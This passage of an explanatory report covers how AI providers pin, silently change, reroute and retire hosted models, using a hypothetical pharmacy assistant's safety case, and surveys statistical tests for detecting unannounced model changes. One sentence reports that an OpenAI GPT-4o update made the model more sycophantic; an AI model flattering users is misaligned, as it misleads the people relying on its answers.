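Pinning helps Claim B (accurate routine answers) most, because the pharmacy accepted an error rate of 4 per cent and a minor change in sampling is unlikely to move that rate far. Claim A has almost no room for change. If Anthropic retuned a classifier and it began to block 1 urgent message in 500, most customers would see no difference, but the pharmacy's miss rate would be at least twice its limit.

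Infrastructure changes are not always minor. Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were in the router, the server configuration and the sampling code. They took effect after the model name had been resolved, so calling a dated snapshot would probably not have avoided them. If Anthropic kept its promise about weights and configuration, the serving stack also caused the shift in bias that Facchini measured in Claude Fable 5.1, which would be significant for a deployer making a claim about fairness.

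Other providers also change the serving stack without changing the model's name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In March, it had fixed a smaller image-encoding bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything, though a deployer with a narrow safety claim might still have needed to rerun its evaluations.

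Deployers are also losing some control over sampling. They could once set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and record it with their test results. OpenAI does not accept custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. A different model can also answer a request that names a fixed one. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code automatically switches to another model when safety classifiers flag a request to a Fable model.

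The pharmacy should therefore split the third step of its argument, that the assistant in service treats urgent messages as the tested one did. The first part would be that the weights are the same, supported by Anthropic's promise. The second would be that the serving stack still delivers urgent messages to those weights and returns the code word intact. The pin provides no evidence for the second part, so the pharmacy would have to keep testing it.

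### Stronger ways to fix the model

Replicate, which hosts models from many developers, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight would produce a different hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so according to Abraham and Bucknall, a deployer who records the hash at the time of testing can later check that the served model is bit-for-bit identical. They found no other provider or host with an equivalent, so the main drawback for the deployer is a narrower choice. Checking the hash also would not reveal a change to a router or filter outside the hashed files.

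Together AI, another host, states the numerical precision at which it serves each model. BF16 uses 16 bits for each weight, FP8 and INT8 use 8, and MXFP4 uses about 4. The host can still change the precision, but the deployer can record the stated value and compare it later with almost no effort. None of the other six hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publishes this information. Replicate is one of the six, so its customers can know that a model has not changed without knowing how far the host has compressed it.

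A deployer can also pay for dedicated capacity. On Azure's version of this, called provisioned deployments, Microsoft does not apply automatic upgrades, and the customer chooses between two ways of migrating:

- In an in-place migration, Azure shifts the traffic to the new version over 20 to 30 minutes. Some patients would get the old version and some the new one during that time, so the pharmacy would need evidence for both.
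- The customer can instead run two deployments and move traffic across at its own pace, which requires enough quota for both at once.

Dedicated capacity lets the customer choose when to change versions, up to the retirement date. The customer pays for it even when few patients are asking questions, and Microsoft still runs the serving stack.

Only self-hosting puts everything under the deployer's control. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a deployer can download a copy and run it on its own or rented computers. It can then freeze the weights, numerical precision, sampling code, filters and hidden instructions together, and no one else can retire the copy.

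The equipment for running a model in-house can be expensive. A model with 120 billion weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would need about 240 gigabytes of fast memory at 16 bits per weight, or about 60 at 4 bits, plus memory for the conversations. The deployer also takes over the work of serving the model, which went wrong at Anthropic in 2025. It needs staff who can find a compiler fault, and it has to build or buy its own safety filters. For a pharmacy chain, the risks of doing this work itself could easily outweigh the risk of a provider's update.

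As a middle course, deployers can rent a dated version of a model with published weights from a different host. DeepSeek's own API serves the October 2026 release under the name deepseek-flash, which in September pointed to an earlier release. Google's *DeepSeek models* lists the same release by its dated name, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, and Google offers DeepSeek models either as a managed service or for customers to deploy themselves. With the managed service, Google would still control the serving stack.

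### The cost of staying on an old version

The main objection to pinning is that the deployer keeps the old model's faults and may miss safety fixes. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus a month after V3.1 because users had reported output that mixed Chinese and English and occasionally contained abnormal characters. A pharmacy pinned to V3.1 would have kept a fault that could corrupt its code word, while customers using the alias for the latest version got the improvement at once. A pinned deployer would also miss the benefit of a new release that was harder to trick into giving dangerous advice.

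The usual reply is that a pin only needs to delay an upgrade until the deployer has tested it. Microsoft lets customers try a new version in a separate deployment as soon as it is released, and keeps the previous major version available until it is retired so that they can switch back. The deployer can then run the same tests on both versions, which is impossible once an alias has moved to the new version and the old snapshot is gone.

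The old version's faults are also partly known. The pharmacists have read and accepted its 120 routine errors, but they haven't read any of the new version's. An update meant to improve a model can introduce new faults, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did when it made the model more sycophantic.

Waiting is not always right, though. Suppose the pharmacy learns that its pinned version misses 1 urgent message in 200, and that a new release is supposed to fix this. Adopting the release untested reduces the expected number of misses only if its expected miss rate is below 1 in 200. A 5 per cent chance that it misses 1 message in 10 would cancel the whole benefit, even if it were otherwise perfect. A day of testing could rule out a failure that large, so the pharmacy should test for a day before switching and run the full set of tests afterwards. Because a miss rate of 1 in 200 already violates Claim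 A, the pharmacy should meanwhile fall back on a plain word search in its own software.

Some safety fixes reach even pinned customers, because the provider makes them in the serving stack. An improved classifier, for example, would protect users of old and new snapshots alike. This is a benefit of the exception in Anthropic's promise, and a reason for providers not to freeze everything. However, the deployer also receives some fixes it has not tested.

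Pinning a version doesn't solve the problem if the deployer never tests its successors. The evidence about the old weights remains valid, but the model's known faults remain too, and the eventual move to a newer version becomes a bigger change. Staying on an old version can also cost more. For example, Google priced Gemini 3.6 Flash below 3.5 Flash. Providers may restrict access to older models as well. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, even though it had not deprecated them. If a second pharmacy chain had then tried to adopt the first chain's tested product through its own new account, it could not have obtained the underlying model.

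## What happens when the provider retires the model?

A pinned version supports a safety argument only until the provider retires it, which means no longer serving it. Providers usually announce the retirement date in a deprecation notice, which also recommends a replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free computing capacity for new ones.

The deployer has to assess the replacement before the old model's retirement date. If the assessment is late, the provider may reject the deployer's requests for the old model or use a different model to answer them.

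### How much notice deployers get

| Provider or host | Notice | Response to a request after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | An error |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | An error |
| Google (Gemini API) | At least 2 weeks for previews; between 0 and 103 days for stable Gemini models in 2026 | An error or another model |
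| xAI | About 10 days in May 2026 | Another model |
| DeepSeek | Between none and 3 months in 2026 | Another model, in the case of V4 Flash |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 2 weeks' warning of a new default version | An error or the default version, depending on the customer's upgrade policy |

OpenAI promises the longest notice. On 11 June 2026 it told developers that it would shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot six months later, on 11 December. The three-month rule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* covers variants built for particular jobs, such as coding or research. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it, and then promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. That exception is sensible, since nobody should have to keep serving a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it means a deployer can't treat six months as guaranteed.

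On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so 61 days later, on 30 November. All five of its retirement notices in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. In 2025 it gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, so the minimum notice period has recently become the normal one.

Anthropic also lists a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but deployers can use them to plan well before they receive a retirement notice. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October, so Anthropic could issue a 60-day notice at any time.

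*Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes a reply that contains Google's promise for previews, which are early versions of a model. Google has not always kept that promise. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later.

A retirement notice also may not reach every deployer. Anthropic emails customers who actively use the model through its own API, but tells those who buy it through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. If the pharmacy bought Claude through Microsoft's Foundry, it could miss the deadline because no one was checking the web page for the dates.

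### An error or a different model

Suppose the pharmacy had pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 and missed the retirement date. From 30 November, Anthropic's API would have answered each request with a 404 ("not found") error. If the pharmacy's software passed a conversation to a pharmacist whenever it received an error, both urgent messages and routine questions would still have reached a person. The queue would have grown quickly, and the staff would soon have found the cause.

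With automatic routing, the provider sends requests for the retired model to another model. The assistant keeps answering, so patients and staff may not notice the change, whereas an error would stop the service and reveal it. But the pharmacy tested a different model, so it has no evidence that the new one gives the code word for an overdose (Claim A) or that its routine answers are accurate (Claim B).

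When a retired model returns errors, a product can fail even if it has fallbacks. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026), a developer on Google's forum posted the logs of a document-reading product that had failed. The product was set up to fall back on other models, but two of those also returned 404 errors because Google had shut them down on 1 June. The developer could see from the error messages which models were gone. Deployers need to track the retirement date of each fallback model, which isn't necessary when the fallback is a pharmacist.

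### Google's routing in 2026

Google used automatic routing for several stable models in the autumn of 2026.

| Retired model | Release | Notice | Routing starts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

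Google announced the routing of 3.7 Flash in its own changelog. The notice and routing dates for the other two models come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party site that republishes Google's entries.

Deployers of 3.7 Flash had no warning in the changelog before the switch. The model's introductory price was due to last until 31 December, so deployers could reasonably have expected the model to remain available until then. On the day of the switch, Google also began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Four months earlier, it had recommended 3.5 Flash to customers leaving its retired 2.0 models. Customers who followed that advice were moved to a second replacement before some of them could have finished assessing the first.

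Gemini 2.5 Pro had looked like a steadier choice. On 18 September Google said its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would keep serving them until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google announced the retirement 45 days later, with 29 days' notice. Routing doesn't guarantee that a product keeps working, because the replacement belongs to a different product line and Google warned of changes that could break existing software. For instance, 3.8 Flash does not support prefilled turns, in which the deployer writes the first words of the model's reply to keep it to a set format. If the pharmacy had used prefilling to control how the code word appeared, it would have needed a new method as well as new tests.

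Argon and Carbon are more closely related and accept requests in the same format. Google justified the routing by saying that existing integrations would keep working. But it also warned that Carbon can generate more "thinking tokens", the text a model produces while reasoning, and told customers to check their output limits and timeouts. This could affect Claim A even if Carbon judges urgency better than Argon. If the pharmacy had set a tight output limit, the model might use it up on reasoning before producing the code word. If the software timed out after ten seconds, a slower reply would not reach the patient.

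### Two retirements that did not go as announced

A deployer cannot always rely on the retirement notice to know whether requests to the old model will fail or be routed to another model. In early May 2026, xAI told customers that it would retire eight models on 15 May. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the notice as saying that requests to these models "will no longer work". Yet xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, last updated five days after the deadline, states that the old names still work and that requests go to newer models. A pharmacy that read the first notice might have planned to let the error send patients to a pharmacist until it had tested a replacement, but an untested model would have answered them instead.

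xAI also chose how hard the replacement would think. It routes requests for Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 at low reasoning effort, unless the customer sets a higher level. A deployer that reads good test results for Grok 4.3 needs to check which level they describe.

One affected developer worked on SpeechMap, a project that had selected Grok 4.1 Fast in March. In a complaint that Willison reproduces, the developer objected to having just spent time and money moving to a model that xAI was now withdrawing.

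DeepSeek changed its plan in the deployers' favour. On 10 September 2026 it released V4.1 Flash, retired V4 Flash and routed requests for the old model to the new one. It also announced that from 14 September it would route requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. V4 Pro had left preview only four weeks before.

DeepSeek justified the retirement by telling customers in an email that its smaller model, V4.1 Flash, had overtaken V4 Pro on all key metrics. The email, which lionkor posted on a web forum as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, also invited customers to report problems from their own comparisons. Four days would have been enough for the pharmacy to run some of its tests, but not for its pharmacists to review the results. DeepSeek then withdrew the plan, saying it would keep V4 Pro available "in response to user demand" and give further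 notice of any change. Customers' objections can evidently change a retirement date, but a deployer could hardly rely on that in a safety case.

### When is routing the safer choice?

The case for routing is that it keeps the service running, which for some products is a safety matter. If the pharmacy had not planned for errors, a patient who wrote about an overdose might see an empty box. A new model that missed 1 urgent message in 500 would break Claim A but still serve that patient far better than no reply. Routing also protects users of small products whose developers have stopped maintaining them and don't read the notices.

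The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written before DeepSeek's reversal, accepts that routing users to another model is less disruptive than breaking a product outright. But it describes an education software developer who has to repeat a content-safety review at each upgrade, because a new model may follow the safety instructions more or less closely than the old one.

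The better choice depends on what the product does when no model answers. An error suits the pharmacy if it has tested the handover to its staff and has enough pharmacists to answer the extra questions. A product with no staff to take over may do less harm on an untested successor, at least for the first few days. The provider can't easily judge this because it sees the requests but not the deployer's fallback arrangements. Azure's upgrade policies address this by letting each customer choose in advance.

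A provider can also warn deployers with brief outages before the final shutdown. GitHub closed its GitHub Models service on 30 July 2026, and scheduled short "brownouts" for 16 and 23 July, during which requests temporarily returned errors (GitHub, 2026). A deployer that had overlooked every email would discover the problem two weeks before the shutdown, and could test its fallback while it could still return to the service. Two weeks is too short for most re-assessments, but a provider could hold the first brownout earlier.

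### One model with several retirement dates

The retirement date also depends on where the deployer buys the model. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude models it manages, so a deployer on either service needs the host's schedule.

A host can stop offering a model before its developer retires it. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, the company planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on 1 May, 45 days before Anthropic retired it. A host can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* lists 15 August 2026 as the retirement date for Grok 4, three months after xAI's own retirement date.

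Companies that resell a model may have little notice to pass on. GitHub offered xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 to users of Copilot, its coding assistant. On 8 May, GitHub gave those users one week's notice and said it had moved the date forward because xAI was retiring the model (*Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1*, 2026). xAI had given its own customers about ten days.

Google retires models on different schedules on the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as supported for a new feature on 16 November, more than five weeks after Google began rerouting requests for them on the Gemini API. What happens after retirement can also differ, since Google Cloud typically returns a 404 error for a retired model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked which of two official pages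 to believe, because one gave no shutdown date for the model and the other gave 20 October 2026.

These differences can give a deployer more time. If Anthropic is about to retire the pharmacy's model and another host will keep it for three more months, the pharmacy could move there. Most of its evidence about the weights would carry over if the new host serves them at the same precision. But the pharmacy would have to repeat the tests that depend on the serving stack, and it would still have to assess the replacement model later.

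### Can the pharmacy finish in time?

Suppose the pharmacy needs 11 weeks to replace a model:

- **Tests, 2 weeks.** It runs its 6,000 test messages through the replacement and scores the replies.
- **Clinical review, 3 weeks.** Pharmacists read every error and decide whether the new ones are more dangerous than the old ones.
- **Approval, 4 weeks.** The pharmacy revises its safety case, and the managers responsible for it decide whether to accept the new version.
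- **Staged release, 2 weeks.** The new model answers a small share of patients at first, then gradually all of them.

The total is 77 days, 17 more than Anthropic's minimum but well within OpenAI's six months. The table shows when each stage would have ended if the pharmacy had started on the day of the notice.

| Stage | Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Replacing GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 September 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
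| Tests end | 14 October | 25 June |
| Clinical review ends | 4 November | 16 July |
| Approval ends | 2 December | 13 August |
| Staged release ends | 16 December | 27 August |
| Retirement | 30 November | 11 December |

With Sonnet 4.5, the provider retires the old model two days before the managers approve the new one. The staged release then cannot go ahead as planned, because the old model has to answer the patients who have not yet been switched. The pharmacy would have to switch everyone at once, or send the remaining patients to pharmacists until 16 December. To avoid this, it would need approval by day 46 of the 60-day notice period, which means fitting nine weeks of testing, review and approval into less than seven. It could save some time by having pharmacists read errors while the tests are still running. Cutting the review would be a poor way to save time, because that is where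 someone would notice that harmless omissions had turned into wrong doses.

With GPT-5, the pharmacy finishes 106 days early. Even if the first replacement failed at the last stage and the pharmacy started again with another model, it would finish on 12 November. With a 60-day period, a deployer has no time to start again after a failed test, so it is under pressure to accept whatever model it has tested.

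The pharmacy can also start assessing a successor before the notice. Anthropic does not expect to retire Claude Sonnet 5.5 before 28 September 2027, so a pharmacy on that model could begin by 13 July 2027 and be ready whenever the notice came. However, Anthropic might soon replace the successor the pharmacy assessed with a better one.

Starting early helps much less at the pace of Google's latest models. If a pharmacy had known that 3.8 Flash would replace 3.7 Flash and started testing it on its release date, 2 September 2026, it would have finished on 18 November, 41 days after Google switched the requests. Testing that began with Carbon's release on 10 November would finish on 26 January 2027, six weeks after the planned switch. Argon will have lasted 63 days from release to routing, so a pharmacy that began its 77-day process when Argon came out could never have put it into full service.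 A deployer with a slow approval process should probably avoid models with such short lives, even when they are better, though 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to predict which models will last.

Deployers also cannot test a replacement before it exists. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a deployer expecting to lose both models in June 2026 wrote that the only available successors were previews. Google kept the models running until December, but the deployer could not have known that when planning the move.

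### When the testing tools retire too

Deployers who keep their tests on the provider's platform face a further deadline. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform, which customers used to run and score tests of their products. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the platform was to shut down on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown date.

If the pharmacy kept its test messages and scoring rules there, it would need to move them to another tool while also changing models. The new tool might score replies slightly differently, for example by treating a code word followed by a full stop as a failure. The pharmacy should therefore run GPT-5 through the new tool before 11 December and compare the results with the old tool's scores. If it waits until GPT-5 is retired, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the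 tool.

Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, are harder to replace. OpenAI stops serving them when it retires the model they were built on, and from 6 January 2027 even active existing customers will no longer be able to start new training on its self-serve platform. A deployer whose safety argument depends on that extra training will then need another way to produce the same behaviour, perhaps through longer instructions, and new evidence that it works. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would give such a deployer more time.

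## Can a deployer detect a change that was not announced?

Providers give a date when they retire a model, but if they change a served model without announcing it, the deployer has only the model's replies to go on. These are often enough to detect a change, and the cheapest method costs about 14 cents a year. Finding out whether the change has broken a safety claim takes far more testing.

### How a test from outside works

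The main methods share a routine:

1. The deployer sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, and saves the replies as a baseline. The best time is the day of its safety tests.
2. Later it sends the same prompts again.
3. It calculates a single number, the test statistic, that measures how far the new replies differ from the baseline.
4. It works out how large that number tends to be when nothing has changed, and raises an alarm if the real one is larger than chance would explain.

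The last step is necessary because a hosted model's replies vary even when the model has not changed. A common method is a permutation test. The deployer pools the old and new replies, then splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the one between the old and new replies, the p-value is 0.01. The deployer chooses a threshold in advance, often 0.05, which is also the share of tests on an unchanged model that will give a false alarm. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects.

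### Comparing the text of the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each on average, and stop each answer at 50 tokens. They score two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the tokens agree. The test statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

average agreement within the baseline + average agreement within the new sample − 2 × average agreement between the two

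Suppose two answers from the same day usually agree at 12 of the 50 positions. If the model has not changed, an old answer and a new one will also agree at about 12, and the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If old and new answers agree at only 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, and a permutation test shows whether 4 is unusual.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their output). The test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected further training more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were not. In summer 2024 the researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published, at no more than $1 per audit, and found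 that 11 differed.

A deployer can also ignore the wording and compare simple features of the answers, such as length. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this. For each length, the test compares the share of old answers up to that length with the share of new answers up to that length. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

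One experiment used fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by several older OpenAI models, and mixed the output of two models to imitate a partial change. Word count was the most sensitive single feature. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected 97 per cent of 3-percentage-point shifts from one model to the other, but no 2-point shifts. With 22,000 texts, it detected 84 per cent of 2-point shifts, but no 1-point shifts.

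The same approach can detect changes to hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's instructions describing it as dark and sad, then told the model to ignore that line. Each book review it wrote looked normal, but across 3,000 reviews the balance of positive and negative language had clearly shifted.

All these text tests are weak at detecting partial changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Model Equality Testing on a large Llama model while a compressed copy answered some of the requests. When the copy answered 20 per cent of them, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20 per cent even when the compressed copy answered every request. That is far below Gao and colleagues' median power, so a deployer should measure the test's power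 on a known change before relying on it. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, a smaller share than any of these text tests detected.

Two simpler methods, classifying a model's text and running standard benchmarks, do worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but the classifiers were right about half the time, which is roughly chance. Benchmark scores also hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8 per cent.

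### Using the probabilities behind the answers

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the token the server finally picked. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, with its log-probabilities. They repeat this, average the log-probability of each candidate token, and do the same later. The test statistic is the average absolute gap between the old and new averages:

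S = (1/n) × Σ |old average for token i − new average for token i|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

One comparison of detection methods used 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year with hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 and would cost $146, while a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training.

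The group then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay fixed. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The method only works where the API returns log-probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, returned them.

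*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for first place. A low temperature makes small changes easier to detect on these prompts. A model gives each candidate token a score z, and the server makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent.

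Exact ties for the most likely first token ought to be rare, but rounding and small variations between runs make them common enough to find. The procedure, called B3IT, sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It collects 50 baseline replies for each of five such prompts. Each later check sends the five prompts three times and compares the mix of first tokens with the baseline. Using several prompts matters because an unchanged model with a two-way tie will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks.

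On a similar benchmark, B3IT scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61. The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One of the hosts, Together AI, confirms in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different 14-billion-weight model. The eight changes amount to roughly 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints were cheap, so this is a poor guide to how often flagship models change.

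### Has the safety claim failed?

A deployer that detects a model change may still not know whether its product is safe. Log-probability tracking would detect a single step of further training, but that step would almost certainly leave the pharmacy's assistant as good at spotting overdoses as before. Even large statistical differences can be harmless. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test, the distance between their answers explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap.

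The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. If the provider tightens a safety classifier so that it blocks messages about overdoses, the letter "x" and the Wikipedia passages will still get through, so the monitor would report no change while Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed) was failing. The pharmacy has to send urgent test messages to detect this failure.

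The deployer also has to send many test messages. Suppose an update raises the miss rate to 1 in 500, twice the limit in Claim A. The assistant then has a 0.998 probability of handling each urgent message correctly, so the chance that it handles 200 in a row correctly is 0.998 to the power of 200, or 67 per cent. A spot check of 200 urgent messages therefore has only a 33 per cent chance of showing a miss.

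| Urgent tests after the change | Chance of at least one miss at 0.2 per cent |
|---|---|
| 200 | 33% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 99.8% |

If the pharmacy draws different messages for each weekly spot check, its chance of having seen a miss reaches 96 per cent after eight weeks. In that time, 160 real patients would have sent urgent messages, and the assistant would miss about 0.3 of them on average. Repeating the same 200 messages would be much less useful, because the assistant may fail only on wordings they don't include.

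For Claim A, the pharmacy can probably afford to run the whole set. Its software can check for the code word, so no pharmacist has to read the replies. If each request, including the leaflets, is 3,000 tokens long and the reply is just the code word, 3,000 tests cost about $27 at the GPT-4.1 prices used above, or about $1,400 a year if run weekly. A model that reasons at length before replying would cost more.

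Pharmacists must read the answers to check Claim B, that routine answers are accurate, but they can learn more from a small sample because errors are common. At the accepted error rate of 4 per cent, 200 answers should contain about 8 errors, and would contain 14 or more by chance only about 3 times in 100. If the error rate doubled to 8 per cent, the pharmacists would find 14 or more about three times in four. They would still need to judge whether the errors had become more dangerous.

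*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a measure that falls between detecting any change and testing a claim in full. It sorts each response into an outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person, and calculates the drift, which is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. For the pharmacy, the outcomes would be an ordinary answer, a refusal and the code word. If 30 of the 3,000 routine messages that used to get an answer now get the code word, the drift is 1 per cent, and someone can review those 30. A changed outcome may be an improvement. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer, so a correct dose could become a wrong one without affecting the drift.

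### Alarms with nothing behind them

Replies to the same prompt can vary even when the model has not changed. The server usually picks tokens partly at random, and the token probabilities also fluctuate, because other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly alter the arithmetic and the next request may run on a different chip. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts with random picking switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those of the same model on their own machines. A deployer that raises an alarm whenever a reply differs from a saved copy will get alarms constantly.

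Frequent testing causes false alarms even with a proper statistical test. A daily test with a significance threshold of 0.05 produces about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. If real changes arrive 0.86 times a year, as in the log-probability study, only about 1 alarm in 20 marks the start of a real change.

Deployers can reduce false alarms in several ways, each of which makes some real changes harder to catch:

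- **A stricter threshold.** The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to roughly 5 per cent. For its live monitoring, the log-probability study reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.
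- **Repetition.** Three false alarms in a row at the 0.05 level should happen about once in 8,000 tries, if the tests are independent. They may not be, because heavy traffic could affect all three.
- **Waiting for the change to last.** The researchers behind B3IT counted a change only if replies had been stable for four days and then stayed different for four more. That rule would miss a fault that lasted an afternoon.
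- **A longer baseline.** As Facchini's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, answers can vary a lot within a single run. Collecting the baseline over several days, at different hours, would show how much variation is normal.

Tests of the claim itself can mislead too. If the assistant's true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, which comfortably satisfies Claim A, a run of 3,000 tests has a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one miss. A single miss is a reason to test more messages, but does not by itself show that the claim is false.

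### Acting on an alarm that nobody can explain

Asking the provider may not help. When the log-probability researchers contacted four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The detection methods do not identify the cause of a change either.

The pharmacy can act without knowing the cause. It can first repeat the test with fresh samples and check its own software, since an edited instruction or a different set of leaflets would also change the replies. If the alarm persists, it should run the 3,000 urgent tests, because Claim A has the least room for error, and have pharmacists read a sample of routine answers. If the results still support both claims, it can record what happened and save the new replies as the next baseline.

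Until those results arrive, the pharmacy has to decide whether to keep the assistant running. Chishti and colleagues propose "compatibility gates" that automatically block a model update until it passes the deployer's tests. A silent update is already in service when the alarm sounds, so the gate would have to take the model out of use instead. The pharmacy could fall back on its plain word search, and switch the assistant off entirely if the urgent tests show several misses. Falling back on word search causes little enough disruption to be used on a false alarm. Closing the service each time would be too disruptive, and staff who had seen ten false alarms would probably start ignoring them.

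### Testing with fewer controls

Providers have been removing settings that the more sensitive methods rely on. Anthropic removed temperature and the related sampling settings top_p and top_k from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions already reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google now ignores the same three settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error in future generations. Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into their instructions, but instructions cannot recreate the near-zero temperature that B3IT needs.

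A setting that is ignored is worse for a monitor than one that causes an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests that specify a temperature for that model still succeed, but the setting has no effect. A deployer running B3IT through OpenRouter could believe it was testing at temperature 0 when the model was sampling normally. Many prompts would then produce more than one first token even though their top candidates were not nearly tied. The search for border inputs would seem to succeed, but the monitor would be far less sensitive than expected.

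Log-probabilities don't depend on the temperature setting, but many providers withhold them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks more expensive. If a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, the deployer can't see the first token. Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on two OpenAI open-weight models on Bedrock for this reason.

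| Method | What the API has to offer | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
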